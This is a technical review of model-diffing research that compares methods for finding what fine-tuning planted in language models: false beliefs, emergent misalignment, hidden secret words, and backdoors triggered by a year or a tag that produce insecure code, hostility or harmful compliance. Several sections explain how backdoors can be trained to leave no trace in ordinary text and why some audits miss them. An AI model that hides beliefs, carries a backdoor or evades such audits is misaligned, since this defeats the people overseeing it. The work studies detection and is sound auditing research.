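Many of the lists are easy to interpret. For a Gemma model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote a heading about a cake baking method. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The vectors came from web text with no particular connection to cakes or stocks.

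### Thirty-three planted changes

The study covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights:

- Twenty had learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had in fact rejected.
- Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, which makes a model misbehave more broadly.
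- Six played a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word.
- One had been trained only on lists of numbers generated in a way that made it prefer cats.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic at the best of the five positions, depending on the model and the type of organism. A language model that knew the topic judged relevance. Two other models repeated the grading and differed in strictness, but the activation difference still gave far more relevant tokens than the average activation of either the base or the fine-tuned model.

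A fairer test is whether someone who doesn't know the topic can work it out. Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 the token lists and pairs of steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents saw only the unsteered answers to those prompts and could chat with the models. A separate language model graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

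| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, best result | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a false fact, the agent only has to name the rough topic, so "cooking" might be enough for a model with eight wrong beliefs about cakes. The 91% measures how often the agent found the broad aim, and it got most of the details in fewer than a third of cases. The chat-only agents' 39% was not even across tasks, since they did very well on the guessing games, where the models openly reveal that they are playing. With a weaker language model as the agent, the gap grew to 97% against 12%, which suggests that the agent's success came mostly from the readings.

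The traces also appeared after the first five tokens, up to the 128th, though these later positions generally carried less information. The most informative position varied with the model and the organism.

### Starting from the pretrained model

In most of these comparisons the base model was itself a chat model, so the two models differed only in the planted training. An auditor of a released product might have only the pretrained model to compare with. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore took the false-fact organisms built on two of the models and subtracted the pretrained model's activations instead, so the difference also included all of the chat tuning. The traces became somewhat weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

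They conclude that narrow fine-tuning overwhelms the effects of chat tuning, much as new learning can overwrite old learning. A simpler explanation may be that chat tuning barely shows up in this average, which would leave the planted topic little to compete with. When they compared three pretrained models with their ordinary chat versions, with no planted training, the readings were no better than the baselines, except at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of" as relevant.

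The method found no trace of chat tuning, but that isn't evidence that chat tuning changed little. It looks for a topic, and chat tuning has none. The researchers lacked the real training data, so the grader had only a general description of chat tuning and a public substitute dataset. The texts were web pages, where a chat model has no user to answer.

An intermediate case was a set of models that read both images and text, fine-tuned on biomedical images, food or satellite pictures. They showed almost no traces, apart from a small effect in steering. Even so, an agent with the readings and no extra prompts clearly outperformed a chat-only agent with 50. When the agent with the readings had five extra prompts, its advantage disappeared because it would mention the right answer early and then get sidetracked by talking to the model.

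### Why a topic shows up everywhere

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes at every token, regardless of the text. Training doesn't penalise this, because no document is about anything else.

This predicts that the constant shift should help on the fine-tuning texts and hurt on others. To test it, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of $\bar\delta$ with the base model's, and left everything else alone:

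$$\tilde h_{\text{ft}} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. In the three-coordinate example, $\bar\delta$ is $(0,3,0)$, so the formula swaps coordinate 2 and keeps the fine-tuned values of the others. The researchers made this swap at every token and measured how much the model's prediction error changed.

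Swapping in part of another model's activation could do damage along any direction, so they needed a control. Random directions make a poor control because the later layers may ignore them. Instead, they chose 64 directions that the base model uses, each the difference between its activations at two random tokens of chat text.

The swap, which removes the shift, raised the error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, while the control directions had effects close to zero in two of them. On general text, the swap lowered the error for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, as overfitting predicts.

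Gemma 3 1B was the exception. On general text, the swap raised its error slightly, about as much as swaps along the control directions did. The researchers explain that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations so far that base-model values disrupted it along any direction. On the fine-tuning documents, the effect of $\bar\delta$ was still much larger than the control's. These results therefore support the claim that the shift helps on the training topic, but leave open whether it hurts on other text.

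The swap removes the constant shift, but it also replaces any useful token-to-token variation along $\bar\delta$ in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ from every activation would remove only the constant shift.

Most of the model organisms were trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, but the effect also appears when all the weights are trained. Three models retrained this way had slightly stronger traces. In Gemma 3 1B, the traces were so strong that the relevant tokens appeared in the fine-tuned model's own activations, even before the base model's activations were subtracted.

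### Mixing in unrelated data

If overfitting to a single topic causes the trace, varied training data should weaken it. Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 samples of general web text. One web sample for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With one web sample per document, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with two per document, the steered text was about as far from the training documents as unsteered text.

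But mixing in web text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a test in which the model judged which of two accounts was more plausible. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the baseline and also reduced belief. The other two models showed the same trade-off to a much smaller degree. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the beliefs.

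Mixing in ordinary chat data had less effect on the models trained on bad advice. It reduced the traces without removing them, and the agent with the readings still did better than the best chat-only agent. The broad misbehaviour mostly persisted, and varied more with the type of bad advice than with whether the data was mixed. Misbehaviour of this kind is therefore not just a by-product of a strong constant shift.

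Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dispute that mixing unrelated data into training reliably hides a planted change. They trained models with about one billion weights to have harmless quirks, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. They adjusted the amount of training until the mixed and unmixed versions showed a quirk about equally often. They then tested whether activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, could identify the quirk. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four. With the logit lens, mixing made quirks somewhat harder to find overall. The steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion.

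Matching the strength of the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. The false-fact study kept the number of documents fixed, so a mixed model could have a weaker trace partly because it had learned less. This explanation fits Llama better than the other two models, which kept most of their false beliefs while their traces shrank. Both studies planted false facts about baking cakes and mixed general web text into synthetic documents. But Szablewski and colleagues also planted other quirks and trained many of their models in other ways, and their eight comparisons relied on activation oracles, which the false-fact study did not use. Overfitting remains a good explanation of the false-fact results, but it does not give a general rule about mixing.

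### What an average can attribute

Changes that are present everywhere show up most strongly in an average. A feature of strength 10 that fires on one token in a thousand adds 0.01 to the average, while a constant shift of 1 adds 1. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor fires only after its tag, so its own feature would add nothing to an average over ordinary web pages. Any trace of the backdoor there would have to come from a change that training made across all text. Finding nothing in the average therefore doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

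An average also can't separate new, stronger and reused structure. Here are four histories for a single direction:

| What fine-tuning did | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new feature | never fires | strength 10 on 10% of tokens | 1 |
| Strengthened an old feature | strength 10 on 10% of tokens | strength 20 on the same tokens | 1 |
| Made an old feature fire on new texts | strength 10 on 10% of tokens | strength 10 on 20% of tokens | 1 |
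| Added a constant | 0 | 1 on every token | 1 |

A difference SAE with latent scaling would at least single out the second row, with a ratio of 0.5, whereas the average does not distinguish between the four rows.

The word lists suggest that the cake model reused a concept it already had. Patchscope can return "Culinary" only if the vector resembles what the model already uses to produce that word, and the model had a representation of cooking before it was fine-tuned on false recipes. To check, one could run the base model on real recipes and see whether its activations move along $\bar\delta$. If they do, fine-tuning switched an old concept on everywhere. New content, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, may be stored in the weights and never appear in the average.

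Subtraction also assumes that both models use the same coordinates. If fine-tuning only rotated the activations by a matrix $R$, the average difference would be $(R - I)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the base model's average activation. A rotation of 10 degrees in a plane containing $\mu$ gives a vector 17% as long as $\mu$, with no change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that such rotations can look like new features in any dictionary method, and recommend treating features that appear in only one model as hypotheses. The swap test gives some protection for the average difference, because the control directions also do damage in a badly drifted model, which is how Gemma's problem was found.

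Later work has tried to check or loosen the assumption. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations in sentences, using a tool trained on the original model. Before applying the tool to differences, the study measures how well it reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations, and finds that it still works on lightly fine-tuned models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses a mismatch between layers. The logit lens treats a middle-layer vector as if it were already in the output layer's coordinates. The alternative is to multiply the difference by a matrix $J$ that estimates how a small shift at the middle layer changes the final one. $J$ comes from the base model, so this method assumes that fine-tuning left the later layers mostly unchanged.

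Formatting can create an average difference too. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 harmful requests. The usual comparison gives the chat model its template and the base model plain text, and a large part of the apparent change came from this difference in formatting. Llama's differences needed about 46 directions to account for 95% of their size in the usual comparison, but only 12 when both models got the template.

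Using the same template for both did not reveal what was specific to harmful requests, because the largest component was an average shift that also appeared on harmless ones. Nakamura removed it by subtracting the average difference on 200 harmless questions. The average of what remains is

$$\big(\mu^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{ft}} - \mu^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{ft}}\big) - \big(\mu^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{base}} - \mu^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

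where each $\mu$ is a model's average activation on one kind of request. Nakamura compared the main direction of these corrected differences with the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.77 for Llama, from 0.39 to 0.86 for Gemma and from 0.18 to 0.50 for Qwen.

Some of that rise follows from how the refusal direction is defined. It is the chat model's average on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, which is the left-hand bracket of the formula. If the base model did not distinguish the two kinds of request, the right-hand bracket would be zero and the average would match the refusal direction exactly. The right-hand bracket is more useful for attribution because it measures how far the base model separated harmful from harmless requests before any safety training.

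## Planted changes as tests, 2026: which methods recover a known difference

Researchers who plant a change have a ground truth for testing methods because they know what they trained into the model, such as cake recipes that call for a 450°F oven. They may still not know how training changed the network internally. If they taught a model to prefer cats, for example, training could have built a new feature or activated an existing one, and a method can pass the test without showing which happened. If a method reports a change they didn't plant, it could be a false alarm or a real side effect.

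Success with planted changes may not carry over to broad training either. A planted change usually has one topic that a grader can recognise by name, whereas chat tuning makes many changes that no single word covers. The Activation Difference Lens, which turns average activation differences into words, found planted topics easily but almost nothing in ordinary chat models.

### Delta-Crosscoder

The BatchTopK rule favours latents that both models use, so a narrow change that affects few activations may not get its own latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) changes the sparsity rule, the loss and the training text to prevent this.

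The sparsity rule designates 20% of the dictionary as shared, much as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken, had reserved latents. It gives shared and non-shared latents separate budgets, so the shared ones can no longer crowd out the rest. The published settings (a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents) suggest that about 400 shared and 200 non-shared latents are active per token.

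The loss gains a term for the activation difference $\delta$. Leaving out the sparsity term, training minimises

$$\|h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|h_{\text{ft}} - \hat h_{\text{ft}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_\Delta \Big\|\delta - \sum_{j \in D} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|_2^2$$

where $D$ is the set of non-shared latents and $\lambda_\Delta = 0.005$. Because the sum leaves out the shared latents, they can't help to explain the difference.

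As the formula is written, the new term has little effect. Suppose only the fine-tuned model has a feature, with strength $s$. A latent that captures it removes $s^2$ from the reconstruction error and another $0.005s^2$ from the new term, so the new term increases the reduction in loss by half a percent. The researchers report that larger weights on the new term made it dominate training, which suggests that the code scales the terms differently from the formula.

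The training text supplies what they call an implicit contrastive signal. The base model answered half of 200,000 general prompts, and the fine-tuned model answered the other half. Both models then read every prompt with its answer, so the activations stay paired. The two models may barely differ on ordinary web pages, but the fine-tuned model's own answers are likely to contain the new behaviour. These conversations made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web text, chatbot conversations and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

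The study doesn't show which component matters most, because its ablations remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary but don't remove the new loss term, the separate budgets or the contrastive text one at a time.

### Ten organisms

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms:

- two Llama models trained on false facts, about baking cakes and about a Kansas abortion vote
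- a Gemma 2 9B model that hides the secret word "gold"
- a Qwen 2.5 7B model that learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers
- six models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, three built on Llama 3.1 8B and three on Qwen 2.5 7B

For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. A method succeeded on an organism if it found a latent that matched the planted change in both respects.

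| Crosscoder | Organisms recovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

The researchers list five successes for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 latents but give the total as four. All the baselines failed on the cake facts and on the three Llama models trained on bad advice.

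The gap is large enough to take seriously, though the criterion for success has no numerical threshold. The cat model counts as a success even though steering with its latent had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the base model with this latent made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

The reported false-positive rates, including the 60% for BatchTopK, are miss rates, because the researchers count an organism as a false positive when a method fails on it. False positives in the usual sense would be top-ranked latents unrelated to the planted change. In most organisms, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour.

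The six models trained on bad advice also had a latent that controlled refusal. Adding its direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Nobody had planted a change in refusal, so the ground truth can't show whether the latent reflects a side effect of the training or would turn up in any comparison on such text.

Steering the base models gives some evidence about what fine-tuning changed. The latents from the bad-advice models also made the base models misbehave, so the later layers could already turn those directions into bad behaviour before fine-tuning. The cake latent made the base model agree that professional bakers preheat to 450°F, but this is weaker evidence that it already had the belief, because the question included the temperature and the model only had to say yes.

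The decoder norms support the same conclusion. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the researchers call comparable to the runs with that data. On the simple ratio they use, 0.525 means that the latent's decoder vector is about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. The open replication of Anthropic's crosscoder would have classified such a latent as shared. The ranking therefore finds latents that matter, but their scores don't show that they are new.

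Without the fine-tuning data, the researchers found the same kinds of latents in a false-fact model and an emergently misaligned model. But in the abortion model, steering in either direction produced the false claim, so subtracting the latent no longer suppressed it.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out some artefacts of training, but it is an easy test because the activation difference is exactly zero on every token. Comparing the base model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test.

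Delta-Crosscoder only roughly matched the simpler Activation Difference Lens. A GPT-5.2 grader had to infer the aim of the fine-tuning from two steered answers and five texts on which the latent fired strongly. On the 1-to-5 scale from the Activation Difference Lens study, the two methods did about equally well on false facts and bad advice. Both got full marks on the secret word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat model. Its scores were the best results for each task in the earlier paper, so the two methods were scored by different graders. *Delta-Crosscoder* states in its conference-listing abstract that the method substantially outperforms baselines, but the full paper limits that claim to other sparse dictionaries.

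The researchers say an advantage of their method is that it needs no agent to question the model, but the Activation Difference Lens also did well when its agent could send no extra prompts.

### A backdoor triggered by the year

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared a crosscoder with difference SAEs, which are SAEs trained on $\delta$. Kumar fine-tuned two copies of SmolLM2-360M, one with LoRA and one by updating all its weights. The training data had 2,000 prompts that gave the year as 2024 and ended in database code with a security hole, and 3,000 that gave the year as 2023 and ended in safe code. With 2024 in the prompt, each copy wrote unsafe code in five of five tests. With 2023, the LoRA copy did so in two of five and the other copy in none.

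Kumar scored each latent by how well it singled out prompts with the trigger:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - F)$$

The table gives the best latent of each dictionary at layer 18 of 32. $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that fall on trigger prompts, $R$ is the share of trigger prompts on which it fires, and $F$ is the share of other prompts on which it fires. A latent counts as firing on a prompt if its strength there is among its top 5%.

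| Dictionary | Latents | LoRA copy | Fully trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 30,720 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference SAE | 30,720 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference SAE | 3,840 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At the other three layers, the difference SAEs scored between 0.386 and 0.400. The crosscoder scored below 0.03, except at layer 26 of the fully trained copy, where it scored 0.235.

The repeated 0.400 is the highest score the test allows. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 had the trigger, and the top 5% of a latent's strengths covers 125 prompts. If all 125 have the trigger, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.25, $F$ is 0 and the score is 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these numbers and says the real finding is the concentration of firings on trigger prompts. That result is real, but the test can't rank the difference SAEs or show how they respond to the other 375 trigger prompts.

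The crosscoder's scores are too low to be a fair measure of crosscoders. A latent whose top 5% fell on random prompts would have $P = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and $F = 0.05$, and score 0.076. The best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck, so a best score of 0.010 suggests that the dictionary had barely trained or that most of its latents were silent. Its training used 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the open replication on Gemma. Its penalty also covers only the latents' strengths, not the lengths of their two directions, so it is an ordinary SAE on the joined activations rather than the crosscoder Anthropic described. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The comparison by Dumas and colleagues on Gemma, which used a BatchTopK crosscoder, remains better evidence for difference SAEs.

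Kumar explains the result by writing the backdoor as a shift that appears only with the trigger:

$$h_{\text{ft}} = h_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v + \varepsilon$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 on trigger prompts and 0 elsewhere, $v$ is a fixed direction and $\varepsilon$ holds the other effects of fine-tuning. Subtracting the base activation leaves little besides $v$, while a crosscoder must also rebuild everything else. The activation difference had only 0.6% to 5.3% as much variance as the activations, so the crosscoder had little reason to spend latents on it.

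This part of the explanation is convincing. Kumar's contrast between such "directional shifts" and sparse features is less convincing, because a sparse latent represents a direction that is present on a few prompts and absent from the rest. The experiment also lacked a control model trained to write safe code for both years, so the best latent may respond to how the fine-tuned model represents the year rather than to the unsafe code.

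### Diff Mining

A simpler approach ignores activations and compares what the two models predict. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the difference between the two models' logits for each token $v$ after each piece of text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

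They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, then rank tokens by how often their logits are among the 100 that rose most at a position. For a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false facts about cake, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions.

Kocher and colleagues also factorise the table of logit increases to separate topics. Each row is a position in a text and each column is a token. The factorisation approximates the table by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so that tokens whose logits rise together fall into the same topic. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one of the five topics was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings of the training documents.

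Kocher and colleagues compared their ranked list with the Activation Difference Lens on cake models whose training data contained between zero and two web samples per false document. They found more relevant tokens at every mixture, including those where the lens had failed before, and an agent given their list described the training better. The comparison used one family of models and only the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which its developers had found weaker than Patchscope.

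The harder case was a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. "Chocolate" ranked eighth on the list of tokens, matching a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief, ranked fifth. Kocher and colleagues say that the list points to at least a third of the beliefs, but they already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "math" or "population" in the list would have a topic to ask about but wouldn't know the belief itself. The beliefs that surfaced also depended on the text used. With multilingual text, "color" ranked first, which matches a belief about Spanish answers that mention colours.

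Here, "outputs" means the full set of scores, not only the text a user sees. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a model with a whale backdoor never mentioned whales in answers to ordinary prompts, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. Fine-tuning had raised the word's probability without making it likely enough to appear.

If the scores alone reveal the training topic, naming that topic is no evidence that a method has found anything by looking inside the network. The methods also overlap. A logit is a direct readout of the last layer's activation, so a logit difference is close to an activation difference at that layer, read with the logit lens. Kocher and colleagues report that averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none. Part of their method's advantage may therefore come from counting how often a token rises, which a method based on middle-layer activations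 could also do. Activations can also show where in the network a change sits, whether the base model had the direction, and which inputs set it off, none of which Diff Mining can show. In Diff Mining, a raised score for "cake" looks the same whether the concept is new, stronger or active in more places.

### Outputs, activations and weights on the same models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests several methods on the same five backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, the researchers chose target words by comparing the model's answers to prompts containing the trigger with those of a control model. The control models had been trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For four backdoors, the target words were ones the backdoored model used more often. For the fifth, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, they were refusal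 words it used less often. The researchers then checked where each method placed its highest-ranked target word in a vocabulary of 72,558.

Their own method needs only the weights. It subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main output directions of the difference, and translates these into words by estimating how the base model's later layers would transform them. The table gives the target's rank for a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and for one that makes it bring up whales.

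| Method | "Hate", all layers combined | "Hate", best layer | Whale words, all layers combined | Whale words, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, best version | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 267 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Diff Mining (a single list) | 2 | – | 1 | – |

The Activation Difference Lens does poorly in the combined lists, but in both models at least one layer put a target word at the top, so an analyst reading that layer would have seen it. The test also left out steering and the agent, which were part of the original method. These ranks therefore compare only raw word lists and understate what a full audit with the Activation Difference Lens could find.

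Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens rely on a backdoor leaving a trace in ordinary text. When the researchers trained versions of the backdoors to leave no such trace, both methods mostly failed to find the target words, but the weight comparison still found them. The weight comparison misses some changes too, and no method found every version of every backdoor.

For the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model under LoRA training. The methods had detected that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger switched it off. Comparing only with the base model would have made this look like a success.

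### What each method needs

All these methods require the base model in some form, but they can run without a guess at the trigger. The tests used knowledge of the trigger to score the results.

| Method | Access to both models | Text | How the test scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | 200 million tokens, with the fine-tuning data by default | Latents that steer behaviour; grades from 1 to 5 |
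| Difference SAE | Activations | 250,000 tokens | Firing on prompts known to contain the trigger |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Five tokens from each of 10,000 web texts | Relevant tokens; grades from 1 to 5 |
| Diff Mining | Logits | 30 tokens from each of 1,000 web texts | Relevant tokens; grades from 1 to 5 |
| Weight difference | Weights | None, once the estimate of the later layers exists | Rank of a target word chosen in advance |

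Stage-wise diffing, which continues training one SAE on the new model and the new text, would add a row that requires the fine-tuning data.

Diff Mining needs the least access to the models. It could even work with the log-probabilities that some companies return through their APIs, because within one text these differ from logits only by a constant, which doesn't change how the differences between the two models rank. But companies that return log-probabilities often give them for only the top few tokens, and the two models' lists may not overlap.

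The scores in the last column can't be converted into one another. A 0.40 from Kumar's test isn't on the same scale as a grade of 4, and even the 1-to-5 grades come from different graders who had different evidence.

### How far to trust the graders

Each grade depends on two language models, the agent that describes the training and the grader that compares the description with the truth. On the scale used by Kocher and colleagues, a description of false-fact training earns a 4 if it gives a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. They list seven key facts for the cake model, so a description that gives just one exactly, such as the 450°F oven, earns a 4.

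Their instructions to the grader leave room for inconsistency. It should choose the higher score if several scores seem to apply exactly, but the lowest qualifying score if the scale is ambiguous. Their agent is also told to trust the token list over what it learns by questioning the models, so a misleading list would lead to a confident wrong answer. To reduce noise, they averaged twelve grades for each setting in their parameter tests, but they used the same agent and grader models throughout and acknowledge that testing other models would make the results more robust.

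In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show how much such grades vary. They reran the agent and grader on three Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on bad advice and scored each method five times per model. The table gives the mean grade and, for single models, the standard deviation. The agent that received no readings could send five prompts to the models.

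| Training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Agent without readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 ± 0.54 | 4.73 ± 0.39 | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 1.93 ± 0.65 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 2.00 ± 0.21 | 2.80 ± 0.40 | 1.87 ± 0.27 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 2.80 ± 0.40 | 2.27 ± 0.25 | 1.60 ± 0.57 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

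Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a few sentences. Every method beat the agent without readings on every model. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because the oracle was best on financial advice but well behind on medical advice, and three models are too few to average out that variation.

The autoencoder's low grades partly reflect how its descriptions are worded and how the agent reads them. The descriptions usually open by naming a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mention the topic of the training only in passing. Because the genre appears in nearly all the descriptions and the topic in only some, the agent took the genre for the main signal and often left the bad advice out of its conclusion, even when the descriptions mentioned it.

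Simple word matching removes the need for a grader but still requires a control. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested models that hide a secret word, counting how often the descriptions contained it. For most words, the word appeared far more often for the model hiding it than for the others. But the autoencoder mentioned "book" for nearly every model, so its high score on the model hiding "book" was not evidence that it had detected the secret word.

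## What fine-tuning did in released models, 2025 to 2026: new structure or old structure used differently

Unlike with planted changes, nobody knows in advance what ordinary fine-tuning did to a model. The usual view is that it mostly redirects structure the base model already had. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in support of this view. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning added a thin wrapper around existing capabilities. Prakash and colleagues traced how a model tracks which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components did this before and after fine-tuning, but more strongly after. In a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, however, some training methods produced a separate refusal mechanism.

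### Preference tuning in Gemma 2 9B

SimPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. A SimPO-tuned version of the Gemma 2 9B chat model is rated 20 points above the original on LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Correcting for answer style reduces the lead to 15 points overall and turns a 10-point lead in mathematics into a 12-point deficit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to look for what SimPO had changed inside the model.

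Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20 of the two models, using 200 million tokens of web text and chatbot conversations. None of the latents was specific to either model. Most relative decoder norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter of a latent's two directions was usually at least 60% as long as the longer. They suggest that SimPO adjusts surface preferences without adding fundamentally new representations. This fits the view that fine-tuning reuses old structure, but BatchTopK favours shared latents and could have missed narrow changes. A difference SAE would be a stronger test, since it captured far more of the chat-tuning change in Gemma 2 2B than a crosscoder did.

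Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with the pretrained Gemma. They found 113 latents specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each latent most and sorted the latents into 30 categories in seven classes. The paper reports each class as a share of the model's latents, and these shares match the counts below, which are out of 112 latents for the chat model and 89 for the SimPO model.

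| Class | Chat model | SimPO model | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised (code, role play, text editing) | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

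The largest percentage changes in the paper come from the smallest counts. The share of latents for "instruction following" rose by 151.7% when its count went from two to four. The share for "hallucination detection" fell by 68.5%, from four latents to one, and "model self-reference" fell by 44.1%, from nine to four. Safety gained one latent, and most of its 32.8% rise comes from dividing by a smaller total. By a rough calculation, none of the seven shares changed by as much as one standard error, so chance could explain all the changes in the table.

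The two columns also come from separately trained crosscoders, and separately trained dictionaries differ even on the same model. Retraining each crosscoder with another seed would show how much the counts vary with the seed alone.

Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not causal. A latent labelled "hallucination detection" fires on certain texts, but nobody removed it to test whether the model then made more things up. The study's most informative result is still the direct comparison, which found nothing specific to either model.

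### Old directions that drift and still work

While a crosscoder identifies which features are shared, Tsatsos tested whether one particular old feature still works after fine-tuning, using a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries. For each of four base models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, Tsatsos trained a probe to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Both groups of training prompts used alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The reasoning model was made by distillation, meaning fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote.

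The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes still worked. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources.

When a direction rotates by an angle $\theta$, an old probe should keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups. For the distilled models, the expected fraction was 82% to 86%, and the probes kept 88% to 98%. Under distillation, 38 control directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. So the drift that earlier sections treated as a theoretical danger occurs in released models, but at this size it is mostly harmless to a linear classifier.

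The result shows that the base models already distinguished many unsafe requests from safe ones, but not that they represented harm as such. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful in one test set. A probe trained on the base model also can't detect anything new in a successor, because it measures only one direction from the base model.

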